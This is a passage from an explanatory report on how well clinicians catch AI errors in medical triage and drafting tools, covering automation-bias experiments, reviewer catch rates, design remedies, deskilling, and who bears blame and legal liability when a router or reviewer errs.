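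With CORA's help, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, which is a good exchange for a clinic deciding whether to offer such a tool. If a clinic counts on physicians to catch the tool's mistakes, the more important cases are the 48 in which the physician began with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. The physicians kept the right answer in 31 of them, or about 65%.

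The citations made a large difference:

| How the physician judged CORA's sources | Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong | Adopted CORA's answer when it was right and theirs was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None supported its answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| At least one supported its answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |

In the top row, skeptical reviewers caught nearly every mistake but also rejected most of the good advice. In the bottom row, reviewers accepted both good and bad advice. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so the questions with misleading sources may have been harder.

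The physicians had good reason to give weight to the sources. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought at least one source supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But sources that seem to support a wrong answer will mislead reviewers, whose job is to catch such errors.

Nurses would receive many of a router's handovers but have taken part in fewer of these experiments. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, recruited 59 self-described registered nurses and nine self-described physicians. Each participant judged AI recommendations for 21 short cases, and the recommendations were wrong in 11 of them. Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones. On average they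 reported less trust in the wrong recommendations, so they seem to have often accepted advice they had doubts about. The researchers did not verify anyone's license, and the participants, recruited through a paid online panel, were not treating real patients.

### Experiments in which clinicians caught most errors

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) obtained a much better result in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. They put 38 intensive-care physicians in a mock hospital room with a mannequin, a chart, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the physician chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed an "AI" recommendation that the researchers had written, and two of the six recommendations were unsafe.

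The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations from being given automatically. The figure rises to 92% if it includes physicians who asked for a senior opinion, which would probably also have stopped the recommendation. In some cases, the "nurse" also tried three times to talk the physician into accepting the unsafe dose, but succeeded only 5% of the time.

However, the physicians would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge may have made them easier to stop. The physicians were under no time pressure, and the researchers had told them that the AI had not yet been tested on new patients.

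Pathologists also did well with AI. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, had eight pathologists read 658 cases twice, four weeks apart, once with an AI and once without. With the AI, their accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7% and their median time per case fell by 18.3%. They were wrong in 8.3% of the readings with AI, so the AI can't have turned a right answer into a wrong one more often than that, and probably did so much less often, because some of those errors would have occurred anyway. The pathologists also agreed with each other more often when they used the AI. This could be because more of them found the right answer or because more of them followed the AI, and the rise in accuracy suggests it was mostly the former.

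Evidence from outside the laboratory is also less alarming than the mammography experiment. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated heart tracings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and presumably caught it in the rest. Unnecessary drug treatment followed in 10%. *For the record* reports that human review reduced the rate of clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Garbled sentences are easy to see, but the paper warns that omissions are harder to find because the reader has to notice something that isn't on the page.

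In a test with 100 invented cancer patients, 7.7% of the replies GPT-4 drafted to patient messages would have been unsafe if a physician had sent them unedited, according to Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs*. The replies physicians wrote on their own differed in content from both the drafts and the replies physicians wrote with the drafts' help. The drafts may therefore have influenced what physicians told patients, even when the physicians edited the wording.

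In live use, clinicians discard most AI-drafted replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise found low use in live pilots and a nearly universal need for editing. Low use limits the damage from bad drafts, but it doesn't show that clinicians can tell which drafts are bad.

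### Why the results differ so much

The experiments did not measure the same thing, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | What clinicians did when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms (Dratsch) | 30% | Gave the correct rating 20% to 46% of the time |
| Six written cases (Qazi) | 50% | Scored about 14 points lower over all six cases |
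| Short cases, mostly nurses (Choudhury) | 52% | Rejected the advice 50% of the time |
| Dermatology questions (Chanda) | About 13% | Kept a right answer 65% of the time |
| Intensive care (Festor) | 33% | Stopped the advice 83% of the time |

The three studies counted caught errors differently. In the mammography study, a radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion but picked another wrong category counted as a failure. In the intensive care study, the physician only had to say "stop" to count as catching the error. The dermatology figure leaves out physicians whose initial answer was wrong, and they were the least likely to notice the AI's mistake.

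Ease of checking probably explains more of the variation than the kind of clinician does. An extreme dose of a blood-pressure drug looks wrong to anyone who works in intensive care. A mammogram rating that is one category too high is less obvious, and the only way to check it is to read the mammogram again. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when a clinician can check its output easily, for example by looking at a marked spot on an image. A physician checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose has to do much of the reasoning that the software was supposed to save. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but a related randomized study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports it. The study's 2,784 participants labelled data with AI suggestions, and they corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort.

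A router's label is hard to check. A nurse can verify a two-word label like "not urgent" only by reading the whole message and perhaps calling the patient.

It is hard to predict from these studies whether real reviewers catch more or fewer errors than the clinicians tested. Clinicians who see an error in every second or third case in an experiment have good reason to be suspicious, so they may catch more than they would in a clinic where the software is right 97% of the time. But they also know that no patient will be hurt, and may take less care.

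Reviewers also have a sensible reason to defer to good software. Suppose a question has only two possible answers, the software is right 97% of the time and a nurse 90%, and their mistakes are independent. In 10,000 cases, they will disagree 1,240 times. The software will be right in 970 of those disagreements and the nurse in 270. A nurse who always defers will therefore make fewer mistakes than one who never does, but will correct none of the software's. To improve on the software, the nurse has to recognize which disagreements are among the 270, despite having learned from experience that the software is usually right when they disagree. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of the errors as the software improves.

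### What happens to 300 errors

If software produces 10,000 outputs and 3% are wrong, it makes 300 errors. If reviewers reject 65% of the wrong outputs, roughly the rate at which the dermatology physicians kept their correct answers, they stop 195 errors and 105 reach patients. If they reject 20%, close to the inexperienced radiologists' result, they stop 60 and 240 reach patients.

Replacing the weaker group of reviewers with the stronger one would stop more errors than halving the software's error rate. If a company halved that rate, the software would still produce 150 wrong outputs, and reviewers who reject only 20% of them would let 120 through. The stronger reviewers let through only 105, even with the original software. A clinic that measures its software's accuracy but not its reviewers' catch rate therefore doesn't know how many errors reach patients.

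Reviewers who reject more outputs also reject more of the 9,700 correct ones. At the rates from the intensive-care simulation, they would stop 249 of the 300 errors and about 2,800 correct outputs. In intensive care, where the physician already had a plan, stopping a safe recommendation may have done little harm. In a clinic where a nurse had to restart each of those 2,800 cases, the repeated work would use up much of the time the software had saved.

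A second reviewer may catch few of the errors that the first one misses. If two people each rejected 65% of the errors independently, about 37 of the 300 would get past both, compared with 105 for one reviewer. *Check the box!*, a study of hiring software that also reviews aviation research, describes a flight-simulator experiment in which crews were as prone to automation bias as pilots working alone. If the second nurse sees the same label and the first nurse's signature, the two checks are not independent, and the number of errors that get past both could be much closer to 105 than to 37.

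### Deciding before seeing the answer

A reviewer who writes down a decision before seeing the software's can compare the two. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes DEFT-AI, a teaching method in which junior doctors state their own reasoning before they look at the AI's recommendation. The intensive-care and dermatology physicians worked in this order, and they resisted wrong advice better than the radiologists, who saw the suggestion while reading the mammogram.

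That comparison is only suggestive, since the tasks were so different. Everett and colleagues did assign the order at random in their trial, and found no advantage in having clinicians judge a case before seeing GPT-4's advice. But GPT-4 was usually right on those cases, so the average scores mostly reflect how readily clinicians accepted good advice. Judging first should help when the advice is wrong, and a trial testing this would need to report those cases separately.

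The software's answer has to be independent too, because the AI in that trial often repeated the diagnoses of clinicians who went first. A clinic would have to get a decision from the nurse and one from the software, each made without access to the other, then compare them.

A nurse who decides every case before seeing the software's answer does as much work as without the software. The clinic gains a second opinion but saves no time, so the method suits serious decisions better than routine ones.

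### Warning signals and explanations

Some designers would rather direct the reviewer's attention to the cases most likely to be wrong. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggests showing radiologists how confident the system is in each output. This works only if the system's confidence falls when it is wrong, and in the psychiatric triage study, the chatbots' confidence did not fall for the emergencies they missed.

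In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 physicians with AI training each assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a green, yellow or red light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9).

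This is one of the few remedies supported by a randomized trial, and it would be cheap to add to a router. The trial can't show whether the benchmark figure or the light produced the effect, because the same physicians got both. A bigger doubt is that the researchers planted the errors in one model's advice, so three other models had a fair chance of spotting them. Natural errors may be harder to detect this way if the models learned from similar data and make the same mistakes. A vague message about chest pain that one model rates as harmless might get a green light from the other three, and a nurse who had learned to rely on the light would then look less closely than before.

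Explanations, which are meant to help clinicians notice when the software's reasons are bad, have a weaker record. In the intensive-care simulation, eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of the physicians looked. They looked more often at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they did not give the explanations more attention or go back to the patient's chart or monitor to investigate. Liu, Han and colleagues also report that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Sánchez's reason is that many explanations are approximations that a separate method produces after the prediction, so they can be persuasive without describing how the software reached its answer.

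The dermatology trial suggests a more limited use for sources. They helped physicians accept right answers, and the lack of a supporting source was a useful warning, but sources that seemed to support a wrong answer were dangerous. If software quoted the exact sentence it relied on, physicians might more easily see when a source did not support the answer, but this would not help when the source itself was misleading.

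### Training, accountability and workload

Planted errors misled the physicians in Pakistan even though they had taken a 20-hour course. Sánchez points out that everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the result doesn't prove it was useless. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. In the flight-simulator study that tested crews, participants who were taught about automation bias and encouraged to verify the system did better than those who were not. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions don't prevent the bias. Both findings can be true if instructions reduce the bias without eliminating it.

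Accountability may also reduce automation bias. *Check the box!* reports that in flight simulator studies, people showed less of this bias when they were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This gives supporters of a fixed boundary some evidence that clinicians decide more carefully when they must answer for the decision. The evidence comes from pilots, though, and a responsible clinician still needs enough time to investigate.

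The evidence that overloaded reviewers do worse is mixed. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency appears when several tasks compete for attention, as they do for a nurse with a full inbox and a ringing telephone. But *Stuck on Suggestions* finds that studies disagree about the effect of time pressure, and suggests that it may depend on the task. None of the main experiments in the table compared light caseloads with heavy ones, so a clinic can't use them to determine how many reviews per hour are safe.

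A limit on how many drafts a clinician reviews per shift is still easy to defend on practical grounds. *For the record* describes a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. If replies to patients took as long, 60 of them would take up four and a half hours of a shift. A clinic that allows only one hour is in effect accepting that the clinician will not check most of them properly.

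Clinics can also remove work that protects nobody. The New York system produced a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply, which gave reviewers more to look at. Reviewers will probably accept too many suggestions if rejecting one takes three clicks and a written reason while accepting one takes a single click. The data-labelling study suggests making accepting and rejecting equally easy.

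### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A clinic could test its own reviewers as the researchers did, by adding a few wrong labels or drafts to the queue, recording how many the reviewers caught, and making sure that none reached a patient. This test would measure the catch rate directly, which counting overrides does not.

Measuring how often reviewers catch errors takes a fairly large number of planted errors. If a nurse catches 13 of 20, the observed rate is 65%, but the true rate could plausibly lie from 43% to 82%. With 130 caught out of 200, the range narrows to 58% to 71%. A clinic could reach 200 by pooling its whole staff over several months, but it would then learn little about any one nurse.

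The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. Nurses would catch a "billing" label on a message about crushing chest pain, so the clinic could overestimate how well they catch subtler errors. A fairer test would use mistakes the router had made, such as the one on the message that mentioned both a duplicate charge and a tight chest.

Planted errors can measure how well reviewers catch mistakes, but the experiment with the nurses gives reason to doubt that they also keep reviewers alert. After every case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been right and gained or lost points. Their trust in the AI fell only modestly over the 21 cases, and overall they still accepted half of the wrong recommendations. Such feedback may work better over months than in a single session, but that is not a safe assumption.

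### Reviewers who lose the skill to review

A reviewer who catches 65% of the errors today may catch fewer in a few years. Budzyń and colleagues looked for such a decline at four Polish centers that had begun using AI in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The AI marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced specialists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the centers began using the AI. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it.

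The patients in the two periods may have differed, and three months is too short to show that the loss lasts. In a randomized trial, an AI system of this kind raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. A specialist whom the AI assists can therefore do without the lost skill as long as the AI stays switched on, but one whose job is to catch what the AI misses still needs to be able to work unaided.

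Trainees who rely on AI before they have learned to reason through a case may never learn to do it, which would leave them with nothing to check the AI against. Liu, Han and colleagues call this "never-skilling". A triage nurse who has only ever approved a router's labels has had far less chance to learn how a dangerous message can sound harmless than one who has spent ten years telephoning patients. One precaution would be to give each nurse a share of messages without labels every week, which would keep the nurses in practice and show how well they do alone.

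### Approving or deciding

The policy scholar Ben Green draws a harsher conclusion from similar evidence. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee software used by governments. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore do harm. An agency can adopt a faulty tool and answer objections by pointing to the person who checks it. The public gets a false sense of security, and the blame for an error can shift from those who chose the tool to the person who approved its output. Green would require agencies to justify using a tool, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it.

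Green wrote about governments, but a clinic could make the same mistake. Suppose a router makes 300 errors in 10,000 outputs. The clinic's managers would never let it act alone, but they buy it because a nurse will approve each output. If the nurse catches 20% of the errors, the managers have accepted 240 errors, only 60 fewer than the number they considered too many.

Green's argument doesn't apply equally to every human in the loop. In the experiments with the worst results, clinicians approved or corrected an answer that was already on the screen. A clinician who receives the dizzy patient's message with no proposed answer makes the decision without a suggestion that could bias it. Supporters of a fixed boundary can therefore accept Green's evidence and use it to make their rule stricter, so that software should pass on the question but withhold its answer at least until the clinician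 has recorded a decision. The World Medical Association's principle, under which a physician reviews the AI's outputs, permits software to show its answer first.

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that putting a person in a pathology workflow is not enough. The design also has to keep that person actively involved, and the institution has to maintain the expertise that oversight requires.

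If clinicians had never seen the software's answer, the dermatology physicians would have stayed at 70.8% accuracy instead of reaching 82.6%, and the lung pathologists at 83.2% instead of 91.7%. Showing the answer after the clinician has decided could keep much of that benefit, but it wouldn't save time, since the clinician has already worked through the case.

Even when the software's answer is hidden, a message's place in the queue still suggests it. A nurse who finds the dizzy patient's message in the routine queue will infer that it can wait. The clinic could prevent this only by mixing the messages the software rates as urgent with the rest, which would give up the main advantage of sorting them. As a compromise, the software could move messages up the queue but never label one as safe. A nurse who reaches the dizzy patient's message late in the evening would then have seen no claim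 that the patient is fine.

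## Who answers when the router or the reviewer is wrong

When a clinic's software harms a patient, the patient may want someone to explain what happened, someone to blame and someone to pay. People often call all three accountability, but one person is rarely answerable for all of them. For example, an insurer can pay without knowing why a message was misrouted, and a nurse may be able to explain every step without being at fault.

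### A symptom report left for two days

The patient who complained about a duplicate charge also mentioned a tight chest. Suppose that message reached the clinic on a Saturday morning and the router labelled it "billing". The patient had a heart attack on Sunday night, and a clerk opened the message on Monday.

| | Can explain | Could deserve blame for | Likely to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it built and tested the software | Hiding a known weakness | Only if the patient proves a defect |
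| Clinic | Why it chose the threshold and who reads each queue | Choosing either carelessly | Yes, if a court finds it negligent |
| Clinician on duty | Nothing about this message | Nothing, without a role in setting up the queues | Unlikely |
| Regulator | Why its rules did not cover the router | Ignoring reports of harm | Very unlikely |

The clinic has the most to explain, because its manager chose the middle threshold. In the earlier example of 10,000 messages, the low threshold would catch eight more serious messages than the middle one and raise 1,470 more false alarms, about 184 per extra message caught. If a nurse needs two minutes per alarm, choosing the middle threshold saved about six hours of nursing time for each of those eight messages. The patient can ask the manager whether that saving justified the risk.

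An individual routing error is harder to explain. The developer may be able to show which words raised the "billing" score, but nobody at the company or the clinic considered this patient's chest symptoms and decided that they could wait.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn would cause many harms for which nobody is responsible. He considered a person responsible if they should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs, or if others may fairly resent or praise them. Either way, the person must have had control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose.

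The manufacturer of an ordinary machine hands control to the user by providing instructions. Users who burn down their houses while using a candle in the normal way are responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. A machine that keeps learning after its sale disrupts this division of responsibility, because neither the manufacturer nor the user can predict what it will do.

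One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. Matthias asks who is responsible when the program wrongly tells a patient that they have cancer. He considers having an expert check every diagnosis, but answers that the program exists for places without one. That is a good answer for a remote clinic without a pathologist, but it doesn't excuse a clinic that sends the message to a clerk when a triage nurse is on duty.

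The gap is also narrower for a router that stays the same between updates, since a clinic can test it and choose its threshold. Matthias anticipates this reply and says that statistics about a machine's performance don't rule out errors, so they can't settle who is responsible. He is right about any single missed message, since nobody chose to miss it. But the clinic's manager chose roughly how many serious messages the router would miss, and had enough control over that number to deserve blame for a careless choice.

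### What the patient would have to prove

A malpractice claim in both the United States and Germany requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty and a causal link to the injury, according to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026). A clinician breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care. American courts traditionally judged this by what other physicians customarily do, and some now ask what a reasonable physician would have done. English courts apply the Bolam test, which compares the clinician's conduct with what a responsible group of fellow professionals would have done, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don’t*. Under all of these standards, a bad outcome alone does not prove a breach.

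They all suit a case in which a clinician made a decision. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) says that an injured patient in England usually sues the clinician and the clinician's employer, because that claim needs the least evidence. Under vicarious liability, the employer pays for an employee's negligence, but the patient must first prove that negligence.

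The patient with the tight chest has no such clinician to sue. The clerk may have been careless on Monday, but the harm was already done. The patient would have to show that the clinic itself was negligent, for instance by letting only clerks read the billing queue. The clinic could reply that its nurses never read messages at weekends, so the right label would have made no difference. The patient might then do better to complain that the portal did not warn people with chest pain to call an ambulance.

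A claim against the regulator would be even harder. Lawton and colleagues expect that a patient suing the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health care in England, would have great difficulty showing that it owed them a duty of care.

### Suing the company that made the software

Product liability lets people claim from a manufacturer for harm caused by a defective product, often without proving that anyone was careless. Lawton and colleagues explain why it has done little for English patients harmed by software. The patient has to identify the defect, which may require expensive experts. The governing statute, from 1987, apparently covers software only if it comes with hardware. Courts applying it also judge the product as it was when supplied, so a fault introduced by a later update may not count.

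The European Union's new product liability directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault and covers AI and other software, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. Patients can also claim for psychological harm. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* adds that the directive broadens duties to disclose evidence and includes presumptions that make claims easier to prove. Both changes matter to a patient who has no access to the router's scores or test results.

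The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. Baird (2026) reports that by September only three member states had finished writing it into national law and twelve more had drafts. Northern Ireland must also implement it, although it is outside the EU, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) preserves other claims under national law, including those based on contract or fault, so a patient could still sue the clinic for negligence.

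Even under the new rules, an error is not necessarily a defect. If a developer tells clinics that its router misses 5% of serious messages, and that figure is accurate, a court could decide that the product works as described. A patient would have a stronger claim if the router missed a far higher share of messages that mixed a symptom with a routine request and the developer had never tested for that.

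### A draft approved in four seconds

In a second case, software drafts a reply telling the dizzy patient to skip tonight's anti-seizure tablet. A physician looks at the draft for four seconds and clicks "approve". The patient has a seizure during the night.

This patient has a much simpler claim. A physician approved dangerous advice without finding out what the drug was for, and the physician's employer will probably pay. But the physician can't explain the decision much better than the clerk could explain the billing label. The draft looked reasonable, and the reasons in it came from the software.

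The physician who spent four seconds on each approval deserves more blame if the clinic expected 20 approvals an hour, which allows three minutes each, than if it expected 600, which allows six seconds. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) describes a hypothetical clinic of the second kind. It buys software that outperforms its physicians in studies, reduces their job to checking the output and gives them more patients because checking is quick. Most of the physicians would probably end up accepting whatever the software suggested, and they could then be blamed for a failure that the clinic had designed.

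In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the same pattern in accidents with other automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's main example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But no instrument in the control room directly showed the cooling water level, and the plant's managers had ignored recurring trouble with its filters. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later found that the car's software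 had failed to recognize the pedestrian and that Volvo's automatic braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and they and their families sued the manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had traced it to the software before the story reached the press. By this reasoning, the clinician who never saw the billing message is fairly safe from blame, but the physician who clicked "approve" is in much more danger because the draft was on the screen and the click is on record.

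Elish writes about how the public assigns blame, leaving legal liability aside. Lawton and colleagues argue that a clinician can become a "liability sink", absorbing legal responsibility for software without understanding or controlling it. English guidance requires a health professional to make the final decision and warns that the professional may be legally accountable for it. The clinician could ask a court to make the developer contribute to the damages, but would have to show that the developer was also liable, and the developer's contract may rule out such claims. *Accidental injustice* (2024) likewise predicts that courts in England and Wales will hold clinicians solely negligent for harm caused by software defects.

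The Medical Protection Society, which funded the work by Lawton and colleagues, defends doctors against malpractice claims and so has an interest in moving liability away from them. The argument is still sound for clinicians who have no real chance to check the software, but weaker for a physician who had three minutes and didn't ask which tablets the patient was taking.

### How mock jurors judge a physician who disagrees with AI

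Few malpractice cases involving AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited about 2,000 US adults and analyzed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. Each person read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose physician consulted an AI system about her chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the physician accepted or rejected its advice. The treatment harmed her in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

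Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American juries choose between experts the two sides hire. Higher ratings mean a lower risk of liability.

| What the physician did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
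|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give standard care | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected advice to give standard care | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted advice to give nonstandard care | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected advice to give nonstandard care | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All four groups judged physicians more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. Among US adults, the difference was 1.90 points in the first experiment and 0.71 in the second. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, judgments of physicians who accepted and rejected the advice did not differ significantly in the second experiment. Giving the standard dose against the AI's advice therefore did not clearly protect the physician, contrary to some legal scholars' worry that the law would punish doctors for following unconventional AI advice.

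The patient was harmed in every version, so the physicians who accepted the advice had followed a bad recommendation, and those who rejected it had overruled a good one. In 2020, participants were more forgiving of following bad advice than of overruling good advice. That is awkward for anyone who relies on clinicians to catch the software's errors.

Experiments on radiology support the same conclusion. *Fault Lines* (Garris, 2025) describes a study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. For a missed brain bleed, 56% sided with the patient when the story included no AI, half when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's all-clears were wrong reduced the share siding with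 the patient from half to a third.

Jurors' judgments also depended on when the radiologist read the scan. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a second study by Bernstein's group, in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care if the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already available, compared with 53% if the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result. AJMC (2026) notes that a second reading may not help when the AI misses the problem.

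Real jurors hear experts, argue with each other and see far more evidence, and most malpractice claims settle before trial. The experiments also begin with an injured patient, but a physician who correctly overrules the software usually prevents the injury, so nobody sues. None of the four studies varied how long the physician spent on the decision, so they can't show how a jury would treat a four-second approval. They do suggest that a clinician who is unsure has a legal reason to agree with the software. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, says that radiologists who wrongly disagree with the AI can expect the disagreement to be used against them, and that patients undergo unnecessary follow-up tests as a result.

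Clinicians in the United Kingdom currently have no legal duty to use AI, according to the law firm Kennedys' *Are we moving towards a duty on clinicians to adopt artificial intelligence*, which also considers whether one will develop.

### Making the developer pay

Developers could promise to pay for the harm their autonomous systems do, as the American Medical Association wants. Patients would then not have to search for a negligent clinician, and developers would have a financial reason to reduce errors, which they are better placed to do than anyone who uses the software. Doctronic, the company in Utah's prescription pilot, has bought malpractice cover for its AI.

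The promise fits a device that does one job the same way everywhere, such as the eye-screening software. An insurer can estimate how many diseased patients the software will miss and set a price. A router's errors depend partly on the clinic. In the earlier example, a clinic that moved from the middle threshold to the high one would have 814 fewer alerts to read and miss 30 more serious messages. If the developer paid for every miss, the clinic would save the nurses' time at the developer's expense. A workable contract would have to fix the threshold or make the clinic pay for misses its own settings caused.

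Developers can also avoid the question by requiring a clinician to sign off on every output. Lawton and colleagues point out that software sold as support for clinicians reaches the market faster and more cheaply than software that makes the diagnosis. The developer may then get easier approval while the physician takes most of the liability.

### Sharing the cost

*Accidental injustice* and Lawton and colleagues discuss risk pooling, in which clinicians and developers pay into a common insurance fund. Radiologists disagree about who should carry the risk. In a European survey that *Radiologist burnout* cites, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favored sharing it with the manufacturer.

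A no-fault scheme goes further and pays injured patients whether or not anyone was careless. New Zealand compensates treatment injuries this way. Matthias observes that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. With made-up figures, a fund that covered ten million messages a year and paid 50 patients an average of $200,000 would need $1 per message plus its running costs.

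This would serve the patient with the tight chest well, because that patient has the greatest trouble proving negligence. But a clinic that pays $1 per message regardless of its record saves no money by choosing a safer threshold. The fund could charge more to clinics and developers with more claims, but it would then have to investigate what went wrong in each case. It would have to do that anyway to give patients an explanation as well as a payment.

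### Recording who decided what

An investigation is only as good as the clinic's records. *How to Establish Oversight for Clinician-Facing Mental Health AI Tools* recommends documenting when and how clinicians use generative AI and how its output influences their decisions, because such influence is otherwise hard to trace in a medical record. For a router, a useful record would contain:

- the full message and the time it arrived
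- the labels, scores, threshold and software version
- everyone who opened the message, when they did, and what their screen showed
- the decision, who made it, and whether that person had already seen the software's suggestion

This record would show that no clinician opened the billing message and that the clinic's settings made this predictable. For the draft reply, it would show the four seconds and how many other drafts the physician had to approve that hour. A high count could shift much of the blame from the physician to whoever set the workload.

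Clinicians have reason to be wary of such records. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions already store the AI's findings permanently with the images, so a lawyer can later find every mark that a radiologist dismissed. If the record shows the disagreement but not the reason, agreeing with the software looks safer. A clinic could reduce this pressure by letting clinicians add a short reason for overruling the software. It could also keep the software's error rate with the record, since mock jurors were more lenient when given that rate. Review times can mislead, because a physician can leave a draft open for three minutes without reading it.

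Lawton and colleagues instead propose software that predicts the likely result of each option without recommending one. For the dizzy patient, it might estimate the risk of a fall after taking the tablet and of a seizure after skipping it. The physician and patient would then choose together. Lawton and colleagues accept that the physician might still be liable, but think clinicians would more readily accept liability for a decision they had understood and made themselves.

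### A decision-maker or a payer

People who would let software decide alone are right that if accountability means only compensation, it does not require a human decision-maker. An insured company can pay for a mistaken decision that no person considered, and it can usually pay more than a nurse could.

Blame requires a person, but that person need not review each case. The manager who set the threshold and the executive who demanded 600 approvals an hour had more control over the harm than the physician who approved the cases. Adding a clinician who has no time to think gives the public someone to blame but doesn't increase anyone's control.

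The case for a human decision-maker therefore rests mainly on the need to explain decisions, and it is stronger for some decisions than for others. If software renews a prescription by applying a written checklist, the record can show which conditions the patient met, and the physician who wrote the checklist can defend them. But the advice to skip a tablet depends on facts that weren't in the message, and only someone who asked for those facts and weighed them can properly explain it. A language model's account of its own reasons may not describe how it produced the answer.

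Strict supporters of the fixed boundary would not accept the checklist either. They think the patient is owed the attention of a person who could have decided otherwise, and that reasons given afterwards are no substitute. No insurance policy or record can satisfy this moral claim. But insisting on it can leave patients who can't reach a clinician without their tablets, and for a routine renewal they may reasonably prefer the tablets to a clinician's attention. Accountability alone gives a clinic a strong reason to have someone call the dizzy patient before changing the dose, but a much weaker reason to have a physician countersign every renewal that meets the checklist.

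## Utah's prescription renewal pilot

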